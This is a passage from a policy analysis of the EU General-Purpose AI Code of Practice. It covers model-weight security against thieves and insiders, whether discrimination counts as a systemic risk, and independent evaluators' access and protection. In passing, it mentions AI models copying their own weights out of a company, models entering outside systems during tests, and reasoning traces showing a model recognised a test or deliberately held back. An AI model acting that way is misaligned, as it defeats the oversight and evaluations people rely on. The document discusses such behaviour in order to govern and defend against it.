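Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. Each company starts by defining a Security Goal (Measure 6.1), which specifies the attackers its security must withstand. The goal must include three groups, two of which the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition defines:

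- **Non-state external attackers.** They are comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure, but no access to the company.
- **Insiders.** These include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. They also include AI models with access to sensitive resources, for example a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Accidental leaks count too.
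- **Other attackers the company expects.** The company must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

The first two groups set a minimum for every signatory, and the third can raise it. A company that expects foreign intelligence services to target its model must include them in its Security Goal and protect the model against them. But the company makes this forecast itself, and leaving states out saves it a great deal of money. The AI Office can question the omission, because the Model Report must describe the Security Goal and how the company meets it. A provider would struggle to argue that no state would want a model that could break into well-defended networks unaided.

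### The measures in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires appropriate measures to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General security (4.1) | Keep intruders out of the company's networks and devices | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Unreleased parameters (4.2) | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised copying | Register of storage locations, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
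| Interfaces (4.3) | Limit which people and programs can reach the parameters | Explicit authorisation, checked at least every six months; security review of software |
| Insider threats (4.4) | Protect against hostile staff and against theft or sabotage by models | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for running models |
| Assurance (4.5) | Check that the protection works | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a team that monitors alerts |

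Most of these are established practices, so Commitment 6 requires less research than the evaluation duties do. Confidential computing, one of the more demanding measures, uses special hardware to shield the weights even while the model is running. The Code requires it only "as appropriate". RAND included it among its urgent recommendations in 2024 but considered it harder to implement than the others.

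RAND also recommended limiting the number of people with access, hardening interfaces and setting up programmes against insider threats. It judged most of the list feasible within about a year, although leading companies had not yet fully implemented it. Appendix 4 turns much of this list into commitments, sometimes in a weaker form. For example, RAND advised companies to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, whereas the Code requires a register of where the copies are.

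Appendix 4.4 contains most of the protections against tampering. Companies must check training data for signs of interference, since an attacker who corrupts the data could damage a model without stealing it. They must also run models in isolated environments. The importance of this measure became clearer in 2026, when several companies' models entered outside systems during tests.

Each entry in Appendix 4 combines an objective with a method. A company may use a different method if it achieves the same objective. For instance, the Code requires companies to keep encryption keys on a particular type of security chip. A company whose data centres use different hardware could store the keys on that hardware if this prevented unauthorised access to the weights just as well. It would have to justify the substitution in its Model Report. A company may also phase in the measures as the model becomes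 more capable, so a version from early in training may need less protection than the finished model.

The requirement for outside security reviews is weaker than that for outside model evaluations. Independent evaluators must normally help test the model, but a company must arrange regular outside security reviews only where its own expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate" to the risk. A company that considers its security team good enough can therefore rely largely on internal checks. It must include any available report from an outside security review in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

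Under Measure 9.3, a company must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to trigger this duty. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

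### Weaker models and open releases

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker would gain little by stealing it, because they could get a better model for free and remove its safeguards. The company must compare its model with a single version of another model, so it cannot claim the exemption by combining the strengths of several.

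The Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. Suppose the company's older model is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws. A criminal hacker would benefit from stealing it, even though its average benchmark score might suggest that it is exempt. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which supports comparing models on the capabilities relevant to each risk.

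The exemption also makes one company's commitments depend on what others publish. According to the newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most known frontier models from China have open weights. Whenever one of these becomes more capable than another company's older model, Commitment 6 stops applying to the older model. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, so the legal duty remains. The company could still argue that modest protection is "adequate" for a model that offers attackers nothing new.

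Commitment 6 also ends once a model's parameters are publicly available for download or the company has securely deleted them. RAND explains that guarding individual copies of a public model has no value. Before publication, the company must protect even a model it plans to publish, because a leak would take away its chance to decide whether publication is safe. Measure 4.2 still governs that decision, and the company cannot reverse publication. Read literally, the commitment would also end if a thief posted the weights online, although the company would still have to report the theft.

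### RAND's security levels and the drafts of the Code

RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one before. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reproduces the scale.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
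|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

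The resources listed for SL3 describe outside attackers. Insiders have less money and expertise but start with access to the company. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of these operations.

Earlier drafts of the Code used this scale by name. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, committed signatories to security in line with SL3. It also encouraged them to "implement and advance research on" stronger measures, in line with SL4 or above, if they expected state-level attackers to attempt theft. The third draft, of March 2025, still required at least SL3, according to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*.

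The final Code no longer uses the SL3 label, but it describes the same kind of attacker. Its definition of non-state external attackers has the same number of people, period and budget, with euros in place of dollars. Signatories do not have to follow the detailed benchmark of security measures that comes with SL3. The final text mentions RAND's report only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that companies can refer to when they describe how their measures meet the Security Goal.

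Some measures also became weaker. The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, even if the company had enough expertise of its own. It also required companies to store weights on dedicated devices and to protect "unreleased algorithmic insights", which are unpublished techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Appendix 4 has no specific measures for these insights, although Recital 115 mentions algorithms.

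The omission leaves a valuable target with less protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen algorithmic insights could therefore save a competitor or hostile state years of work. They are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A detailed list of measures to protect them would have intruded on staff more than the list for weights does.

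The final Code is stricter in other respects. The second draft's measures against insiders were only background checks and staff training. The final Code also treats AI models as possible insiders and adds isolated environments, checks for tampered training data and periodic tests of staff integrity.

The final Code of Practice omits the last draft's encouragement of research towards SL4, as the law firm Covington notes in *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025). Recital (f) still encourages companies to advance the state of the art in safety and security, but it doesn't specify a security level or type of attacker.

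The final Code is stricter than the second draft in one respect. The second draft only encouraged stronger protection at companies that expected state attackers. The final Code requires these companies to include such attackers in their Security Goal and take appropriate measures against them, though it gives less specific encouragement to develop the methods they would need.

Those methods were far from ready in 2024, when RAND published its report. RAND considered it infeasible at the time to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. Its proposals included hardware that would let people use a model without exposing its weights, physical limits on how fast data could leave a secure network, and completely isolated networks for research. RAND estimated that such measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and doubted that this would happen unless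 someone actively asked for them. The draft's encouragement would have been a weak request of this kind.

### Companies' security levels and state attackers

Companies can leave details out of their published summaries if disclosure would weaken security. This is reasonable for technical details, but it makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies had roughly completed SL2 and were moving firmly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker noted that this information was not public. The estimate is one person's impression and cannot establish whether any particular signatory meets its goal.

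If the speaker's estimate is right, many companies were still working towards the Code's minimum at the time of the talk. That minimum is one level below SL4, which covers the standard operations of state-backed groups. Each of the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 such operations a year, according to the scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. RAND argued in 2024 that AI companies needed to consider attacks by states because of the possible consequences for national security. A company that shares this view has to set its Security Goal above the Code's minimum.

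Reaching SL4 would change how a company works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues associate the two highest levels of security for algorithmic insights with isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might be impossible without government help, so companies could be unable to comply on their own if a regulator demanded SL4 from every provider.

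Strict secrecy would also make safety research harder. At the higher levels, companies divide information so that few people know all of it, but a team investigating a model's behaviour may need broad access to its internals and training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conference talks as one way staff may accidentally reveal secrets, yet safety researchers use such talks to share their methods. The Code addresses part of this conflict by requiring companies that give evaluation teams deeper access to a model to consider the security risks and protect against them.

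*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes work outside the Code on SL5, the highest security level. A group called the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies can adopt. The post also reports that companies' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. If the task force succeeds, its methods could become part of the state of the art, and the AI Office could then expect more from companies whose Security Goals include protection against states.

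## Fundamental rights in the assessment of risks

A model can harm people's rights even if no one steals or tampers with it. A program that ranks job applicants might use a model exactly as its provider intended and still mark down people from one ethnic group.

Protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's aims under Article 1(1), and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) includes negative effects on them. Under Article 3(49), a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights can also be a serious incident, which providers of models with systemic risk must report. But Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Most of the dispute over rights in the Code concerns this condition.

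### The two levels of Appendix 1

Appendix 1 of the Code, in the edition of the Future of Life Institute, sorts risks into two levels. The upper level (Appendix 1.4) contains four "specified systemic risks", which signatories must always treat as systemic:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to develop or acquire.
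- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

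Only the entry on manipulation mentions fundamental rights, which it says such capabilities could undermine.

The lower level (Appendix 1.1) consists of five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A signatory must draw on these examples when it lists the risks its model could pose. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic and fully assesses only those.

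If capability tiers are unsuitable for judging a rights risk that reaches this stage, the Code lets a signatory use other criteria, which it does not allow for the four specified risks. This flexibility makes sense for discrimination, which does not grow in obvious steps as a model becomes more capable.

### A hiring tool put through the tests

Suppose dozens of software firms build CV-screening tools on the same model, and early tests suggest that the model gives lower scores to applicants whose writing shows traces of a minority dialect. The provider should put discrimination on its list of possible risks, since Appendix 1.3 names "discriminatory bias" as a potential source of systemic risk. It then checks the risk against Appendix 1.2, which lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, taken from Article 3(65), and six contributing ones.

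| Characteristic | Hiring example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: specific to high-impact capabilities | Older and smaller models are biased too | Doubtful |
| Essential: significant impact on the EU market | Qualified people lose jobs, and employers hire less suitable candidates | Probably, if many employers use the tools |
| Essential: can spread at scale through the value chain | Every tool built on the model can inherit the bias | Yes |
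| Contributing: grows with capabilities | Studies disagree | Unclear |
| Contributing: grows with reach | More employers means more unfair rejections | Yes |
| Contributing: develops quickly | The tools can reject thousands of people before anyone notices | Probably |
| Contributing: compounds or cascades | Losing a job can affect income, housing and later applications | Arguably |
| Contributing: hard to reverse | Employers rarely reopen old applications | Probably |
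| Contributing: a few actors cause disproportionate harm | One provider's training choices affect many employers | Arguably |

The risk could have most of these characteristics and still be excluded at the first row. How easily it is excluded depends on what "specific" means. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three readings.

The strictest reading would exclude risks that the Code always treats as systemic. Under this reading, a category of risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models. This would rule out discrimination, because older models also discriminate, but it would also rule out cyberattacks, because older models can give some help with those too.

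Under the broadest reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that advanced models have, even if weaker models share it. Generating text would count as such a capability, so discrimination would easily qualify as a risk. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this kind of open reading but conclude that the Act does not support it. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which makes little sense if ordinary text generation counts.

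They therefore settle on an intermediate reading, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the hiring example becomes an empirical question of whether the new model discriminates more, or more harmfully, than a weaker one.

The research that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed on how bias changes as models grow. Some studies find that larger models trained on feedback show less explicit bias, while others find that implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than in openly prejudiced statements, grows with size in the Llama and GPT families. These studies tested models that are now far less capable than the most advanced ones, so a provider could not settle the question for a new model by citing them and would have to compare that model with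 a weaker one.

This comparison would itself be research on fundamental rights, but the Code does not specify how thorough it must be. The scientific standards in Appendix 3 apply only to evaluations of risks that the signatory has already identified as systemic. A provider could therefore rule out discrimination as a systemic risk on much weaker evidence than it would need to show that the risk was acceptable.

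Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This argument is weaker than the rest of their analysis because the Code treats reach as a contributing characteristic, and reach alone does not make a risk specific to advanced capabilities. The argument is stronger if the capabilities cause the wider use. For instance, employers might wait until a model can competently assess a whole application before letting it reject applicants without human review.

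The requirement that a risk have an impact on the EU market is less of an obstacle. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring prevents a good match between workers and jobs, which is an economic effect. They also argue for reading "market" broadly, as a space that EU law has based partly on fundamental rights. This broader reading matters more for harms such as loss of privacy, whose economic effects are harder to show.

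If the provider decides that discrimination is not systemic, it does not have to write scenarios for it, evaluate it to the Code's standards or bring in outside evaluators. The AI Office can challenge this decision and ask for the record of it. Signatories recognise that, in cases of doubt, they should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith and in light of how probable and severe the harm is.

### How discrimination left the fixed list

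Earlier drafts did not leave this decision to the provider. The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, listed five risks that signatories would always treat as systemic. Four closely resembled those on today's list, and the fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The draft described this as a risk from "model propensities", excluded intentional misuse from it, and gave two examples that fit the hiring case closely: widespread use in high-stakes automated decisions, and downstream products that inherit discriminatory patterns.

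The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, had already criticised similar wording in the first draft as too narrow. CDT (2024) argued that the term "large-scale" could lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom equality law most needs to protect. It also opposed the word "illegal", because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

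The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) moved non-discrimination to a list headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration". Signatories had to assess a risk from this list only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The draft gave two reasons. The drafters had "sharpened" the fixed list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought some of the omitted risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital companies.

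The second draft's wording had made it easier to apply the first of these arguments to discrimination, because it attributed the risk to propensities, whereas Article 3(65) refers to capabilities. Loss of control also depends partly on propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, but a model needs advanced capabilities to escape human control and can rank applicants unfairly without them.

The final Code restored part of what the third draft had removed. Fundamental rights became one of the five types of risk that every signatory must consider, instead of a subject for "potential consideration". The Code also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the potential sources of systemic risk, but it did not return discrimination to the fixed list.

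### The objections

Before the drafters made these changes, sixteen organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president of the Commission. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), argued that the third draft had turned the investigation of risks into "an optional risk selection process by model providers". It also objected to the downgrading of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. However, the drafters had moved only discrimination from compulsory assessment to optional selection. The second draft would have required the code's signatories to consider the other two risks, but did not include them on its fixed list.

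The final Code only partly addresses this objection. Providers must now consider rights, but they still decide which risks to rights receive a full assessment. The signatories' complaint about outside evaluators also still applies, because these evaluators test for the systemic risks that the provider has identified, and the Code does not require them to check whether the provider missed any.

The letter also challenged the drafters' reliance on existing industry practice. According to CDT, only one of the company safety frameworks that the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination. If the Code follows existing practice, it will tend to omit what companies have neglected. The letter cited a list of hazards for general-purpose models, compiled by the engineering consortium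 MLCommons, as evidence that providers could do more.

The critics' legal argument relied on recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. Article 56 requires codes to take such approaches into account. Some of the Act's negotiators, representing the Parliament and the Council's former Spanish presidency, also rejected the narrow reading in a letter to the Commission on 25 March 2025. The letter is useful evidence of what they had intended, but a court would give more weight to the adopted text, which contains the word "specific".

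CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) tried to show that discrimination meets the drafters' own test for systemic risk, under which the risk must increase with a model's capability. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds in current models, discrimination passes the test. A single finding like this would not justify treating discrimination as a systemic risk in every model, but it is a good reason to make providers check for it.

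CDT also noted an inconsistency over serious incidents, and the final Code retains it. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must tell the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model's involvement led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The signatory may therefore have to report a harm it was never required to test for.

Hacker and colleagues criticize the Act itself for requiring that a systemic risk be specific to advanced capabilities. They argue that a risk can be systemic whether or not the model is advanced, and give the example of older image models that people use to make fake nude pictures. The requirement can also exclude a harm because better models cause it less often. Advanced models invent facts less often than older ones, but their inventions may be more convincing. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. A provider could argue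 that its new model makes such errors less often, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which companies to regulate. The legislature could still confine the duties to providers of large or highly capable models, to spare small companies the cost, but those providers would have to assess serious risks of every kind. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter, by contrast, asked the Commission in their statement on the final text to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

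The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that signed the joint letter, said that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and considerably weakened the safeguards since the first draft. It still called the third draft "significant progress", partly because the draft made it harder for providers to avoid outside assessment.

The drafters' reading of the definition is a good reason not to presume that discrimination is a systemic risk in every model. It is a much weaker reason to let a provider dismiss the risk without a careful comparison, because under the most defensible reading of "specific", whether the risk is systemic depends on evidence.

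### Whether other EU laws fill the gap

The drafters also argued that other laws would deal with the risks they left out. For the hiring tool, the most important of these are the Act's own rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover recruitment tools and require firms that sell them to manage their risks to fundamental rights. But the 2026 amendments moved the start of these rules to 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the drafters could have expected.

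Even then the duties will fall on the firm that builds the tool. CDT points out that the firm's risk management need cover only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. Those include some risks from the underlying model, although CDT infers that none would be covered. A firm that builds a hiring tool can test it on applications that differ only in dialect, correct the scores or choose another model. But it usually cannot retrain the model, and dozens of firms would each have to find the same fault.

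They might also lack the information to do so. CDT notes that the third draft required model providers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but did not require them to share that documentation with the firms using the model. Those firms would have had to rely on a general promise to provide any further information they needed to understand the model and comply with the Act.

The Act also requires public authorities and certain private organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights. This duty does not cover ordinary private employers. Many products fall outside the high-risk rules. A careers chatbot that steered women towards lower-paid work probably would, although it could run on the same model as a high-risk system.

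Data protection law leaves a different gap because it does not clearly require a model's provider to find out whether the model treats dialects differently. The GDPR gives applicants some protection against an employer that screens them, because the employer processes their personal data, but it may not apply to the model itself. CDT cites a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, under which a model may count as anonymous and fall outside the law. The authorities decide this case by case. Article 4a of the AI Act allows the provider to use sensitive data to test for differences between dialects but does not require the test.

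The DSA comes closest to what the critics wanted. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights and expressly mentions non-discrimination. Hacker and colleagues observe that this duty does not depend on whether the risk is specific to advanced technology or affects the EU market. For example, a very large social network that shows job advertisements would have to consider whether its algorithm hides better-paid jobs from women.

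But the duty applies only to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. CV-screening software sold to employers is not an online platform, so the DSA would not cover the hiring example. The duty is more useful when a model is built into a large platform. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider whose model is part of such a platform can presume that its DSA assessment meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

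That presumption is only as reliable as the assessments behind it. CDT cites an early analysis of platforms' first reports, which found that the platforms had focused on risks from users' behaviour and paid less attention to the design of their own services, including their algorithms. The DMA adds little because it contains no duty to assess fundamental rights.

These laws would give a rejected applicant some protection, mostly against the employer or the firm that built the tool. None of them clearly requires the model's provider to test for the bias before release, unless the provider also sells the hiring tool or runs a very large platform. The drafters' argument is therefore stronger for harms that arise from one use than for a bias that appears in many products because they are built on the same model.

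### Research with the people affected

The Code does invite providers to study how their models affect people. Measure 3.1 lists interviews with members of the public, surveys, community consultations and "other participatory research methods" among the ways to gather "model-independent information". In participatory research, the people a technology affects help to shape the study, for example by choosing its questions or interpreting its results. The measure also mentions effects on vulnerable groups.

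In the hiring example, a provider could work with disability organisations and people who have spent years caring for relatives. They might point out that the model treats gaps in a CV as a sign of unreliability, which a standard test that only swaps names would miss. Interviews alone could not show how common the problem was, since rejected applicants seldom know a model assessed them. The provider would need to turn what it learned into tests, and under Measure 3.2 such information will inform the design of evaluations.

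A signatory does not have to use these methods. They come last in a list of examples joined by "and/or", after web searches and literature reviews, and a provider may choose whatever is appropriate to the risk. The measure also applies at the analysis stage, after the provider has identified a risk as systemic. Measure 2.1 does require providers to consider model-independent information when they first list possible risks, so a consultation could alert them to a neglected harm. But a provider that never consults anyone is less likely to learn of the harms that would have justified a consultation.

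The Code also offers an opportunity to consider fundamental rights after a model's release. Measure 3.5's examples of monitoring include user feedback, frequent dialogue with affected people, and support for studies by universities and civil society. Signatories must take these examples into account but need not adopt all of them.

Public documents are a poor guide to whether providers do any of this. The summaries that signatories publish need only describe the results of their risk assessments at a high level, so a company does not have to disclose publicly whether it consulted anyone. The AI Office is better placed to find out, because it can ask signatories for records of how they assessed their risks.

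## Access and legal protection for outside researchers

A university group could investigate a bias like the one in the hiring example without waiting for the provider or the AI Office to act. It could send the model thousands of applications that differ only in dialect and compare the scores. Anyone with an account can do this on the public version of a commercial model. But safety training and filters can hide what the model would otherwise do, and the provider may hide the reasoning that led to a score. The provider may also close the account if the tests breach its terms of use.

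The Code addresses these obstacles in two separate provisions, Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5. Appendix 3.5 covers independent evaluations before release, as part of the full risk assessment. Measure 3.5 covers independent evaluators' access after release, as part of the company's monitoring of its model. The table summarises the terms, using the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
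|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, who agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see | Independent evaluators who meet criteria that the company sets and publishes |
| What they may see | Whatever the evaluation needs, including, as appropriate, reasoning traces, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, internal activations, relevant training data and past test results | The most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, and the reasoning traces of both, if available |
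| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests, with 20 business days as an example | No stated period |
| Who pays | The company provides access, computing power and engineering support, but the Code does not cover evaluators' fees | The company gives access free of charge, but need not cover other costs |
| When the company is excused | The model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model, or a proper search found no qualified evaluator | The model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model |

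Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and reach their conclusions free from its control. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI company would probably not qualify. The Code does not specify how much paid work is acceptable.

Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. They can show that a model recognised a test or held back on purpose. The version with the fewest safety mitigations is often a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the hacking example, the public version might refuse even if the model could carry out the attack. Evaluators could check by giving the helpful-only version the same task.

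Evaluators may be given access to the model's internal workings before release, but the Code does not guarantee this access afterwards. The company can let them query the model through an API (a connection for outside software), invite them to its premises, supply hardware or publish the model's parameters.

A company that cannot find a qualified evaluator before release must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must explain in its Model Report why it has no such evaluator. If evaluators took part, the report must include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe the access, time and other resources they had. The company can instead have the evaluators send this description directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder to present a rushed test as thorough.

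Both kinds of access cover only risks that the provider has identified as systemic, so a provider that had decided discrimination was not a systemic risk would have little reason to give the university group the model version with fewer safeguards.

### Protection against retaliation

Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. Suing them for breach of the terms of use would be legal retaliation, and blocking their accounts would be technical retaliation. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

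- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not pass it on and delete it as soon as legally feasible.
- They do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
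- They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the value chain. Disclosing findings under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
- They follow the company's public procedure for responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities.

An evaluator who crashes the model by accident therefore keeps the protection. The last condition gives evaluators less security because the company writes the procedure they must follow. Under the Code, that procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the company learns of the findings.

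A longer delay is possible only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A longer delay would be reasonable if, say, an evaluator found a phrase that unlocks the model's strongest hacking abilities and the company could not fix the problem in six weeks. But the Code sets no maximum for the extension and does not name anyone to settle disagreements about it. An evaluator who publishes after 30 business days against the company's wishes could lose the protection if the exception turns out to apply.

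Signatories also may not train their models on the inputs or outputs of these tests without the evaluators' express permission. A model trained on a test may pass it next time without becoming any safer. Signatories may still study the results to assess and reduce systemic risk. A stricter rule applies before release, when they may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without permission.

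The promise rules out only legal and technical retaliation. A company that disliked a report could still decline to hire the same testing firm again, and a firm with only a few possible clients might soften its conclusions to avoid this.

### What changed after the December 2024 draft

The second draft of the Code committed signatories to a "safe harbour regime", meaning protection for outside assessors who follow agreed rules. It also listed "potential" performance indicators, which were weaker than the commitment itself. Under these indicators, assessors would receive access to released models within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances, and could publish their findings after giving the company 60 days' notice. A safe-harbour policy would protect them from legal or financial consequences if they acted in good faith and followed the rules.

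The final text is better for evaluators whom a company has admitted. They can publish sooner, because 30 business days is about 42 calendar days. Their access is free, and the Code now explicitly includes reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. The draft's measure on access after release mentioned only "deployed models". The final measure also sets out the conditions for protection, which the draft left to each company's policy.

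The final Code also strengthened the requirements for evaluation before release. The draft required a company to get an outside assessment of a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The final Code makes outside evaluation the default, and a company has to justify leaving it out.

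Researchers who do not yet have access fared worse. The final Code dropped the 30-day deadline, the draft's description of access as "non-restrictive", and the indicator under which the Model Report would include all independent test results. It does not mention financial consequences. Assessors who tested a model before release lost an express guarantee against retaliation, since the final promise appears only in the measure on monitoring after release. They keep control over the publication of their findings when the company includes their reports in its Model Report, but otherwise depend on their contracts.

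### Researchers outside the scheme

The criteria that companies publish for admitting evaluators after release must be "suitable", a term the Code does not define. A company could demand a security certification that specialist firms hold and most university departments do not. Companies must admit an "adequate number" of evaluators, but the Code gives no figure. The number may also differ between versions of a model, so a company could let fifty groups test its public model and only two test the helpful-only version. The AI Office could question such a choice, but a rejected applicant has no right of appeal under the Code.

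A researcher who does not join the scheme lacks the protection described above. If a doctoral student uses an ordinary account to find a way around the model's safeguards, the Code does not prevent the company from closing the account or, if its terms and national law allow, suing the student. Companies must offer outsiders a secure channel for reporting security problems, and the Code suggests rewards for people who find flaws, but neither measure includes a promise not to retaliate. The safest option for the student is to study a model with downloadable parameters, because nobody can remotely cut off access to a downloaded copy.

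### The Digital Services Act and the AI Office's own evaluations

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives researchers who study large online platforms a legal route to data that the platforms do not publish. A researcher applies to a national regulator, normally the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. If the regulator grants "vetted researcher" status, it sends the platform a reasoned request, and the platform must provide the data within the period specified.

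To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can protect the data. They must also make their results available free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them.

The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and may do so only if it does not have the data or if providing it would create significant vulnerabilities for the security of the service or for confidential information. It must then propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, by contrast, the company sets the criteria and selects the evaluators.

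Article 40 also requires platforms to give qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, access to data that is public on the service. The researchers do not need a regulator's approval for this access.

Article 40 of the DSA covers access to data, so it does not entitle researchers to a helpful-only model or its reasoning traces. Like the DSA's duty to assess risks, it applies only to very large platforms and search engines. Researchers could probably use it to study how Grok's images spread on X, but not to test a model that a company sells to recruitment firms. It also has no equivalent of the Code's promise not to retaliate. Rules for AI models could usefully combine the DSA's independent selection of researchers with the Code's protection for publishing.

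The AI Act gives compulsory access to the AI Office rather than to outside researchers. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, after consulting the AI Board, to check compliance when the information it has obtained is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for access to models among the enforcement actions that would become possible in August 2026.

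The Commission's power under Article 92 applies even to companies that have not signed the Code, and it does not depend on a company's selection criteria. But the experts it appoints investigate on the Commission's behalf, so a university group with its own research question cannot use Article 92 to demand access. The group could try to persuade the scientific panel that a model deserves attention.

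### How much access evaluators have had

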